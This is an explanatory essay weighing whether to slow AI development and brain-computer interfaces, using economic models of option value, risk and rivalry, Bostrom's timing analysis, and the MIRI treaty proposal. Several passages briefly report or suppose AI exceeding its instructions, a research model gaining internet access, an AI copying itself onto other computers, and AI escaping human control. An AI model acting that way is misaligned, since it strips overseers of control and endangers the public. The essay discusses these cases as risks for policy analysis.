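The plan gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan also doesn't settle where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't. Amodei would put such decisions in law.

OpenAI would measure a model partly by its perplexity, which is how uncertain it is, on average, about the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at solving problems without appearing to approach the limit.

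### Merging and human values as reasons to slow down

Merging is not among the reasons given for any of these campaigns or company pauses. The open letters come closer to the worries about human values. The 2023 letter asked whether people should automate fulfilling jobs and build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The 2025 statement listed disempowerment, the loss of freedom and dignity, and human extinction among its concerns.

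The companies had narrower reasons for their pauses. OpenAI was worried about hacking and about agents that exceeded their instructions, and Anthropic wanted stronger security and alignment. Alignment involves human values, but even a perfectly obedient AI could leave people less able to make up their own minds.

Altman and Brockman's proposal goes further, because they think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it became too intelligent for them to understand. They want to preserve individual agency and freedom as well as safety. Their proposed limits on AI would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

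They don't mention brain implants, but merging is one way people's abilities might grow. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, and OpenAI helped fund it. If the limits on AI rose whenever some people became more capable, a successful brain interface could allow more powerful AI, and anyone without the interface would fall further behind.

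## The argument for waiting until questions are answered

Altman and Brockman want limits on AI that rise as safety methods improve, which makes sense only if people learn something useful while each limit holds. The wider argument for waiting depends on this too. Some steps, such as replacing brain tissue with chips or handing power to an AI that nobody can switch off, may be impossible to undo, and important questions about them are still open. Time can help people answer these questions, and a delay is likely to prevent greater losses than it causes. Someone who accepts all this should wait even if they think the technology will probably turn out well.

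### What an open choice is worth

Two economics papers explain why waiting can be worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could either preserve or develop. If they preserve it this year, they can still develop it next year, but they can't restore a wilderness once they have developed it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a proposed ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

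Suppose a new technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. (All the figures in this example are only illustrative.) Using it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

so it looks like a good bet. Now suppose that a delay costs 5% of the value. If people learn nothing in the meantime, they make the same bet later and get 0.95 × 40 = 38. If they find out for certain whether the technology is safe, they use it only if it is, and get 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5. If *p* is the chance that the delay settles the question, waiting is better when

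85.5*p* + 38(1 − *p*) > 40

which means that *p* must be more than about 4.2%.

The option value here is 85.5 − 38, or 47.5. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that it exists only because people learn while they wait. A pause in which nobody studied the problem would simply lose 2. The case for waiting also weakens quickly as delay becomes more expensive:

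| Cost of the delay | Value if people learn nothing | Value if they learn everything | Chance of an answer needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 85.5 | 4.2% |
| 20% | 32 | 72 | 20% |
| 40% | 24 | 54 | 53% |
| 60% | 16 | 36 | Waiting never pays |

The size of the possible loss matters too. If an unsafe technology caused a loss of only 50, because people could withdraw it quickly, using it now would be worth 85, and even a delay that was sure to settle the question would gain just half a point. If it caused a loss of more than 900, using it untested would do more harm than good on average, so people would have to choose between waiting and giving it up. Most people would surely put the loss from human extinction well above 900 on this scale.

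The example leaves out rivals who might use the technology first. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas people adopt AI gradually. Economists have found cases of gradual investment in which the prospect of learning more later doesn't favour caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice, though Fisher was defending a result he had helped to prove.

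### Why a more powerful technology can call for more patience

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found that if the possible damage from AI is large, its greater potential to help people can be a reason to start using it later.

They imagine an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, since an AI that writes better can also produce better disinformation.

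Each year without a disaster is a reason to think there won't be one. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After *t* years without one, the remaining chance is

0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) ÷ (0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) + 0.8)

or about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to switch gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm.

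If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the safest sectors should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 40. If the new one grows by 3.8%, the safest sectors should switch after about 9 years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60. They should wait longer because a faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

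The decades should not be taken literally. In the example, the two technologies start out equally productive, so the first sectors to switch gain almost nothing, whereas AI already beats older methods at many tasks. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. Their model also deals mainly with using a technology, not inventing one. It gives governments a reason to keep AI out of the riskiest sectors until a later date while letting companies use it freely elsewhere, but no direct reason to stop the training of new models.

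Their assumption about damage seems to fit merging minds with machines well, because a brain implant that could change what people want would be more dangerous the better it worked.

### Harms that appear too late

Waiting works best if people can discover a danger before they depend on the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that they often can't, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

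The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* (2026) that asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer all followed this pattern. Their inventors meant to help people, and early critics got little attention because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to dispute. Nielsen thinks markets are good at preventing harms that customers notice at once. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, because a crash is impossible to miss. Markets do much worse when harm builds up slowly or falls on someone other than the customer. An AI company will therefore probably fix a chatbot that insults its users long before one that gradually weakens their judgment.

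People may also fail to notice that a question exists. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million, because a form of lithium they thought would not react added greatly to the blast. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Waiting another year might not have helped, since the designers thought they already knew how lithium behaved.

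Nielsen sees the same problem with brain interfaces and uploading. They might help people compete with AI, but they could also speed up a race towards power that nobody can defend against. He isn't sure whether they would make matters better or worse. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct. For merging, that means favouring a headset over an implant, and it supports Turner and Schneider's advice not to replace healthy brain tissue.

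### Which questions time can answer

The open questions about AI and merging human minds with it are partly technical, partly empirical and partly philosophical, and a delay would help with some more than others.

More time would probably help researchers answer the technical question of whether an AI's alignment holds as it becomes more capable, because they can try a method, see it fail and try another. But they need suitable models to test these methods on. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no comparable general-purpose model to study and relied largely on theory and toy experiments, so a pause then would probably have taught them less than one today. Even now, tests on a weak model may be poor evidence about a strong one, because researchers can't learn what a model would do if it were able to escape human control by testing one that isn't.

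Whether reliance on AI changes people's values is an empirical question, and some of the evidence can't be hurried. A child who starts using a chatbot at six will take 12 years to become an adult, however fast computers get. A pause in training new models wouldn't stop this research, because people would go on using the old ones. The pause might even make the results more useful, since a ten-year study of one chatbot means less if the company replaces it every few months. Researchers also need a comparison group of people who use little or no AI, and they would lose it if everybody adopted AI at once.

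If such a study found that heavy chatbot users cared less about privacy than other people, the finding couldn't show whether chatbots had corrupted the users' values or the users had changed their minds for good reasons. That question is already partly philosophical, like the questions of what consciousness is and what would survive a merge.

Waiting has rarely settled questions of this kind. John Locke set out the modern puzzle about personal identity in 1694, and philosophers still disagree about it. If the chance of settling it had been 4.2% in each year since then, the chance that it would still be open today would be less than one in a million. The true yearly chance has presumably been much lower, so on the worked example's figures, a short delay wouldn't be worth it for this question alone. Neuroscience could still narrow the disagreement about consciousness, for example by showing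 more precisely which brain processes accompany conscious experience.

### Philosophical difficulty and the long reflection

For the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, this poor record is a reason to worry about AI. He argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he lists five ways people might manage it:

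1. They solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
2. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from humans.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives but before people settle space, and humans spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
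5. AIs obey their users and keep them safe until enough of those who care about philosophy have found the answers.

Wei Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and people's own weaknesses could easily spoil any of these.

The fourth is a version of what philosophers call the long reflection. *What is existential security?* sets out the three phases that Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020), with the long reflection in the middle. Humanity would first make existential risk low and keep it low, then work out what is truly valuable, and only then try to achieve its full potential. *Long reflection* reports William MacAskill's suggestion that the reflection might take a million years. Stefan Torges subtitled his article on the subject for the research group Forethought "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." AI might shorten the reflection, but perhaps not by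 much if people themselves have to change.

Neither Ord's scheme nor Wei Dai's list requires delaying AI for a million years. Ord puts safety first because even small risks add up. A 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe would mean about a 63% chance of one within a thousand years. The long reflection is therefore a weak argument for delaying AI until philosophers agree. It is a better argument against steps that would end the search for answers, such as a permanent dictatorship or a merge that changed what people cared about before they had decided whether they wanted to change.

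In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, one commenter suggests that a pretty good future may require much less philosophy than the best possible one. Wei Dai accepts that people could get lucky in this way but doesn't want to rely on it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is most hopeful that the fifth way, building an obedient AI, will "just work". Such an AI could help people think, and could hold back a question that might distort their values until they knew how to handle it. Wei Dai replies that the AI may have to ask its users many questions in a fast-moving world, and that nobody knows how to tell which ones are safe. He also expects companies to work more on AI's technical ability, which customers pay for, than on its philosophical ability.

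In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that people generally can't verify philosophical answers, which makes it harder to train an AI to find them, but sees reasons to hope that AI might become good at philosophy anyway. If it does, slowing AI could also delay the answers that people were waiting for.

Philosophers might never agree, however long they had. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Wei Dai and his interviewer discuss whether agreement is necessary or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Europe's Catholics and Protestants are a somewhat encouraging example. They largely stopped fighting over doctrine without settling it, because they found ways to live under the same laws. This would be harder with uploads. If half the public thought a billion uploads were suffering and the other half thought they felt nothing, any law about how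 to treat them would look monstrous or absurd to one side.

### Questions that only use can answer

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers as time passes, however little they use it. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and objects that some harms may appear only in real use. In that case, people who wait learn nothing, so waiting has no option value.

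Suppose a technology does 10 units of good a year if it is safe and 100 units of harm a year if it isn't, with a 15% chance that it isn't. A year of use loses 6.5 units on average. But if people learn during that year whether it is safe, and can stop if it isn't, the second year gains 8.5 on average, for a net gain of 2 over the two years. If they can't stop, the second year loses another 6.5 on average. Gans finds that fast adoption is often best when people can reverse it. When they can't, a little early use may still be worth the risk because of what people learn from it.

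This reasoning applies much better to chatbots, which a school can ban next term if pupils stop learning, than to chips that replace brain tissue.

A limited trial offers some of the benefits of both waiting and using. In the earlier example of a technology worth 100 or −500, suppose 1% of people use it during the delay. They gain 1 if it is safe and lose 5 if it isn't, for an average gain of 0.4, so the trial is worth running even without counting what people learn from it.

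Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose such a system. A regulator would either allow an AI's release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or withdraw the product. They prefer this to taxing AI companies for expected harm, because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else about the dangers and a regulator can't see what they believe. Britain's financial regulator introduced similar trials in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Claude Mythos model a restricted release, partly to learn about its risks before more people could use it.

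Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm in the short run is, on average, a fair guide to harm in the long run. That may be reasonable for fraud, but a six-month trial of a brain implant could reveal infections without showing what 20 years of use would do to someone's loyalties. A trial also has to contain the harm. If an AI could copy itself onto other computers, a trial with 1% of users might cause as much damage as a full release. The AI might even cause that damage without having any users. The model that led OpenAI to pause in September gained access to the internet while still in research.

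### When to stop waiting

People who promise to wait until they get it right may never stop waiting. In the worked example, suppose that each year of delay has the same 10% chance of producing an answer. Waiting another year will then look worthwhile every time. There is a 12% chance that people will still be waiting after 20 years, by which time the technology will have lost almost two thirds of its value.

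They can avoid this by treating a lack of progress as evidence. Suppose they start out thinking the question is equally likely to be unsolvable or to have a 10% chance of being solved each year. The chance of an answer in the first year is then 5%, which is enough to justify waiting. After four years without an answer, they should put the chance for the next year at just under 4%, which isn't enough. They should then decide on the evidence they have, which could mean giving the technology up if the possible loss is very large.

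In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Wei Dai suggests that short delays may help surprisingly little because AI could go wrong in many separate ways. Suppose people have to solve all of ten independent problems. If a short pause raises the chance of solving each one from 50% to 60%, the chance of solving all ten is still only 0.6%. If a long pause raises it to 95%, the chance of solving all ten is about 60%. This argument is weaker if some of the problems are minor, or if one good idea would solve several at once.

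Agreed tests would give a delay a clearer end. The 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence" doesn't specify what evidence should persuade scientists that superintelligence is safe. If companies and governments agreed on that evidence in advance, it would be harder for a company to lower the standard after spending billions on a model, or for its critics to keep raising it.

Such tests could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose one catches 80% of unsafe technologies but also wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Waiting for the result and obeying it is worth

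0.95 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 500) = 67.45

compared with 40 for going ahead untested.

But tests can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. Any safety test that assumed lithium-7 was harmless would have passed the Castle Bravo bomb. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Wei Dai distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can easily understand from those they can't. Leaders probably won't release an AI until the problems they understand are solved, but they may well release it with the others unsolved. He argues that solving the obvious problems can therefore do harm, by bringing the release forward while the obscure ones remain. This seems too pessimistic if the obvious problems are deadly themselves, but it is a good reason to spend part of any delay looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

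## The costs of waiting and the problem of rivals

Delaying AI to look for unknown dangers would do harm, much of it to sick people. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that worked as hoped might save many of them. Anyone who delays also can't be sure that rivals will do the same.

### Whose lives count

Delay looks most harmful to someone who counts everyone who could ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies. Every second of delay in settling space would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

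He nevertheless concluded that such a person should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would waste at most 1% of the available time. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would make up for that loss. By the same reckoning, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one in a billion.

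People alive today can't wait 10 million years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what would be best if only their interests counted. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means living for about another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it at once lengthens the average life when

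1,400(1 − *x*) > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but waiting until it is safer is often better than either. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die of other causes, but an immediate launch would have had a 20% chance of killing them anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is about 2% of people missing out on a very long life. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. The table shows some of the other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

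| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done. The best delay also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount later years by 3% a year, the centuries they hope to gain count for much less, and the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

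Bostrom advises moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before putting it to full use. Researchers would learn most during that pause, because they could study the real system. He notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, everyone would have less reason to hurry.

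In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and much of what living people want. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

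Bostrom says he is examining one moral view and isn't recommending a policy. He considers people's love for their grandchildren, but thinks their love for their grandparents may roughly offset it. That reply doesn't cover people who simply want humanity to continue. He also treats death as the worst outcome in his calculation, although a lasting dictatorship might be worse.

### How much risk prosperity can justify

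AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction this could justify. In his simplest example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so the risk is equivalent to losing about 6% of their consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

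How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

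Jones (2025) remarks in lecture slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have. He therefore also considers an AI that halves the death rate. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI makes consumption unlimited | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
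|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but a lower death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. The case for moving quickly therefore depends mostly on medical advances. If less powerful AI could find many of the same cures, people could get much of the benefit without superintelligence.

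Jones compares using a dangerous AI with never using it, and leaves out the option of making it safer first. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include this option and, after correcting an error in the code, found that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that losing all future generations is much worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

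Spending more on safety might reduce the danger without delaying AI much. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk would be worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

### How slower growth could prolong the danger

Slowing technology could make a catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if the world is already dangerous, halting progress means living with the danger indefinitely. They imagine a disaster that returned humanity to 1924 conditions. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century. If such setbacks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

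If the present stage of technology carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe a year, and people need 100 years to reach a safe stage, the total risk is about 18%. If they progress at half the speed, they need 200 years, and the total risk is about 33%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, for the reason Jones gives. Risk could therefore rise and then fall, as pollution has in many countries, and faster growth would make the safer period come sooner. In an updated version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may well be high.

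This argument works best for dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons. But much of the danger from superintelligence may come from creating it. If each invention carries a fixed risk, ten inventions are equally dangerous whether people make them in ten years or a hundred. Slowing down can help if hurrying makes each one riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is unclear in such cases, and that a complete halt would be safest if all the risk came from new inventions.

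They also discuss technology as a whole, and acknowledge that speeding up vaccines while holding back tools for engineering germs may do more for safety than changing the speed of everything. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that their argument probably fails if the peak risk is high enough, as it might be with AI. People could also lower the peak by putting more resources into safety without changing the rate of growth.

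### The chance of being overtaken

The worked example in the last section, a technology worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it isn't, left out rivals. Using the technology at once was worth 40. A delay with a 20% chance of settling whether it was safe was worth 0.2 × 85.5 + 0.8 × 38, or 47.5, so waiting was a little better. Now suppose that a careless rival might use the technology first, and that this would leave everyone with only 20. If *q* is the chance of being overtaken, waiting is better when

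47.5(1 − *q*) + 20*q* > 40

which means that *q* must be below about 27%. The limit depends on how much people expect to learn and on how much damage the rival would do:

| Chance that the delay settles the question | Value of waiting with no rival | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken if the rival leaves 20 | If the rival leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47.5 | 27% | 16% |
| 50% | 61.75 | 52% | 35% |
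| 100% | 85.5 | 69% | 53% |

The threat of a rival is a good reason to reject a delay that would teach people little, but a much weaker reason to reject one that would probably settle the question.

The calculation assumes that acting first keeps the rival out. If the rival would release its own careless version a month later anyway, acting now is worth less than 40. The chance of being overtaken isn't fixed either, because the rival may be hurrying only because it fears losing.

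Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that AI development is an arms race. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that the winner of this one may be the AI itself. Companies and countries are moving fast, but *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that it isn't clear this serves even their own interests.

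Suppose two countries are equally close to building superintelligence. A hurried project has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If nobody dies, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 50. A country that hurries always beats one that doesn't, and otherwise each has an even chance. On average, the first country gets:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
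| First country is careful | 67.5 | 30 |
| First country hurries | 60 | 45 |

A country does better to hurry if its rival is hurrying. But if the rival is careful, the country does better to be careful too, even though it could certainly win by hurrying. So neither country has a reason to cheat on an agreement to go slowly, provided each can see that the other is keeping to it.

The result changes if losing is bad enough. If the loser got less than about 33, hurrying would be best whatever the rival did, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks an authoritarian state would use superintelligence to rule the world forever may put the value of losing close to zero. For that person, only an agreement that countries can enforce would make it safe to slow down.

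A company can also slow down without any agreement by using its lead over competitors for extra safety work. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads now last only a few months, which is partly why Anthropic's six-week delay may give the world only a few extra days.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

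People can keep making better chips and thinking of better methods during a pause in training. Suppose that each year the computing power available for the largest training run doubles and the amount needed for a given result halves. After a three-year pause, the first new run could have 8 times the computing power and use it 8 times as efficiently, making it equivalent to a run 64 times the size of the last one. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and that people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between. In an extreme case, the pause might last until someone could build a dangerous model on an ordinary home computer, where nobody could control it.

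Normally, though, the jump would at most bring AI back to where it would have been without a pause. It would probably fall short, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them, and researchers would learn less about methods without training large models. Governments could also raise the limit gradually. If they let the largest training run double in size every three months, a 64-fold increase would take 18 months, which would leave time for tests at each step.

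Bostrom thinks a pause could also come too early. If nothing went wrong, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. This supports his preference for a late pause, but a late pause is risky too, since a model can do harm before its release.

### Checking that others have stopped

Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. These centres are hard to hide because the largest use as much electricity as a city. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which makes the supply easier to track.

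Rivals have accepted close inspection before. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors when it took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly building an enormous germ-weapons programme.

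In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. Members would have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at a monitored site, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer. MIRI's researchers think this would be enough if countries adopted it now, but they admit the political will is missing and better training methods could undermine it.

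Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, which a university department might own. Countries could monitor a few hundred giant data centres with satellites, electricity records and inspectors, but finding every pair of servers and every scientist doing forbidden research would take far more surveillance. Bostrom fears that enforcement this strict could lead towards a worldwide totalitarian system, while looser enforcement would leave the work to secret programmes and uncooperative states. If governments exempted their armed forces, AI research might move into the military, with less public oversight.

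A short pause on the largest training runs would avoid much of this danger, because it would end before governments had to keep lowering the limit and watching more people.

Countries have sometimes held back without strict enforcement. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby since, although the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't binding and the United States has no federal ban. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison, and no other country rushed to catch up. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that preventing a dangerous machine is at least as obvious a plan as building a safer one first.

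Cloning is an easy case for restraint, because a cloned baby brings its country little money and no military power. Vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year, are a harder case. From 1979, a US rule held back work on them for more than 25 years because of fears that they might cause the heart damage they were meant to prevent. Regulators can evidently restrain something very valuable, but they may also do so for too long. Bostrom worries that a worldwide ban on superintelligence could similarly become permanent, because no country would be left where the work could continue.

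## Whether to slow AI, brain interfaces or both

Governments could slow AI, brain-computer interfaces, both or neither. The two choices affect each other because healthy people's most urgent reason to merge with machines is that AI is getting ahead of them. Slowing AI would make merging less urgent, and slowing interfaces would leave people unmerged for longer as AI improves.

Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 5 years and implants good enough for healthy people in 25, and that governments could delay either by ten years. These dates are invented, but they show how the policies differ:

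| Policy | Years until superintelligence | Years until implants for healthy people | Years people spend behind AI before they can merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow neither | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Slow only AI | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Slow only interfaces | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| Slow both | 15 | 35 | 20 |

If governments slowed neither AI nor brain interfaces, people would feel pressure to merge with AI long before they could do it safely. They might push regulators to approve implants early, or hand more decisions to chatbots, which need no surgery. Researchers would have only five years to study the effects of chatbots before superintelligence arrived. But patients would get new devices and treatments soonest, if the AI was safe.

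Slowing only AI halves the gap and gives researchers ten more years before superintelligence. Patients would keep their implants, and limits on the largest training runs would hardly affect the small models that decode brain signals. People waiting for AI to find new drugs would lose more than these patients. The gap might shrink by less than ten years, because slower AI would probably mean slower neuroscience. This policy would not address Rafferty's fear that dictators will control people through implants.

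Slowing only brain interfaces would give researchers more time to study implants and stop people from rushing into operations they couldn't undo. But AI would keep improving, so people would have more reason to want those operations, and they could still merge with it through chatbots. Another country might also keep developing interfaces. *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rates China's work on interfaces as world-class.

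Slowing both leaves the gap at 20 years but gives everyone ten more years to prepare for it. The pressure to merge would come later but might be just as strong. Governments would also have to police two technologies instead of one.

Anyone who thinks people must merge with AI to stay safe has a strong reason to slow AI down, because that would give brain interfaces more time to develop. Musk's argument for Neuralink therefore also supports slowing AI.

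### What a delay would cost patients

Slowing brain interfaces could greatly harm people who can't move or speak. Implants have let paralysed people use computers, and they have also helped stroke survivors communicate again, according to the Council of the European Union's *From vision to reality* (2024). Most people with ALS die within five years of their first symptoms, so implants delayed by ten years would come too late for most of those who have the disease now.

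Governments could avoid most of this harm by restricting only implants for healthy people, which nobody sells yet. That might still hurt patients somewhat, because investors probably fund companies such as Merge Labs partly in the hope of a mass market. But stopping trials would hurt them much more.

### Making people smarter during a pause

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI, and they agree with other critics that implants can't enable people to keep up with it. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. But they also want humanity to use the halt to make people smarter, mainly through biotechnology.

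In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that only looks right, much as alchemists couldn't tell that their methods would never make gold. People one or two steps smarter than Einstein might be able to. They would also come "pre-aligned", since their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI development would have to stop first, because even these researchers might need decades and couldn't win a race.

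Biological enhancement avoids some of the objections to merging with machines. An enhanced brain would still be made of neurons, so there would be no new reason to doubt that its owner is conscious. No company could rewrite a person's genes overnight with a software update, and no hacker could take control of those genes. Enhanced people also can't copy themselves, so competition between them would take place over generations instead of weeks.

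Other objections apply just as strongly. Parents might feel they had to enhance their children because other parents were doing it, and countries might feel the same about their citizens. Unlike an adult offered an implant, an embryo can't refuse an edit, and the person it becomes may pass the edit on to their children. Smarter people might also come to value different things, or become better at manipulating others.

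Yudkowsky and Soares take the danger of a power grab seriously, but think it is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly and they work in a well-designed institution. But nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. In the forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter whose company works on gene editing suggests reducing sociopathic tendencies, but says that the genes behind personality interact in complicated ways and that researchers would need more data to find the right ones. People may therefore learn how to raise children's intelligence before they can make them kinder.

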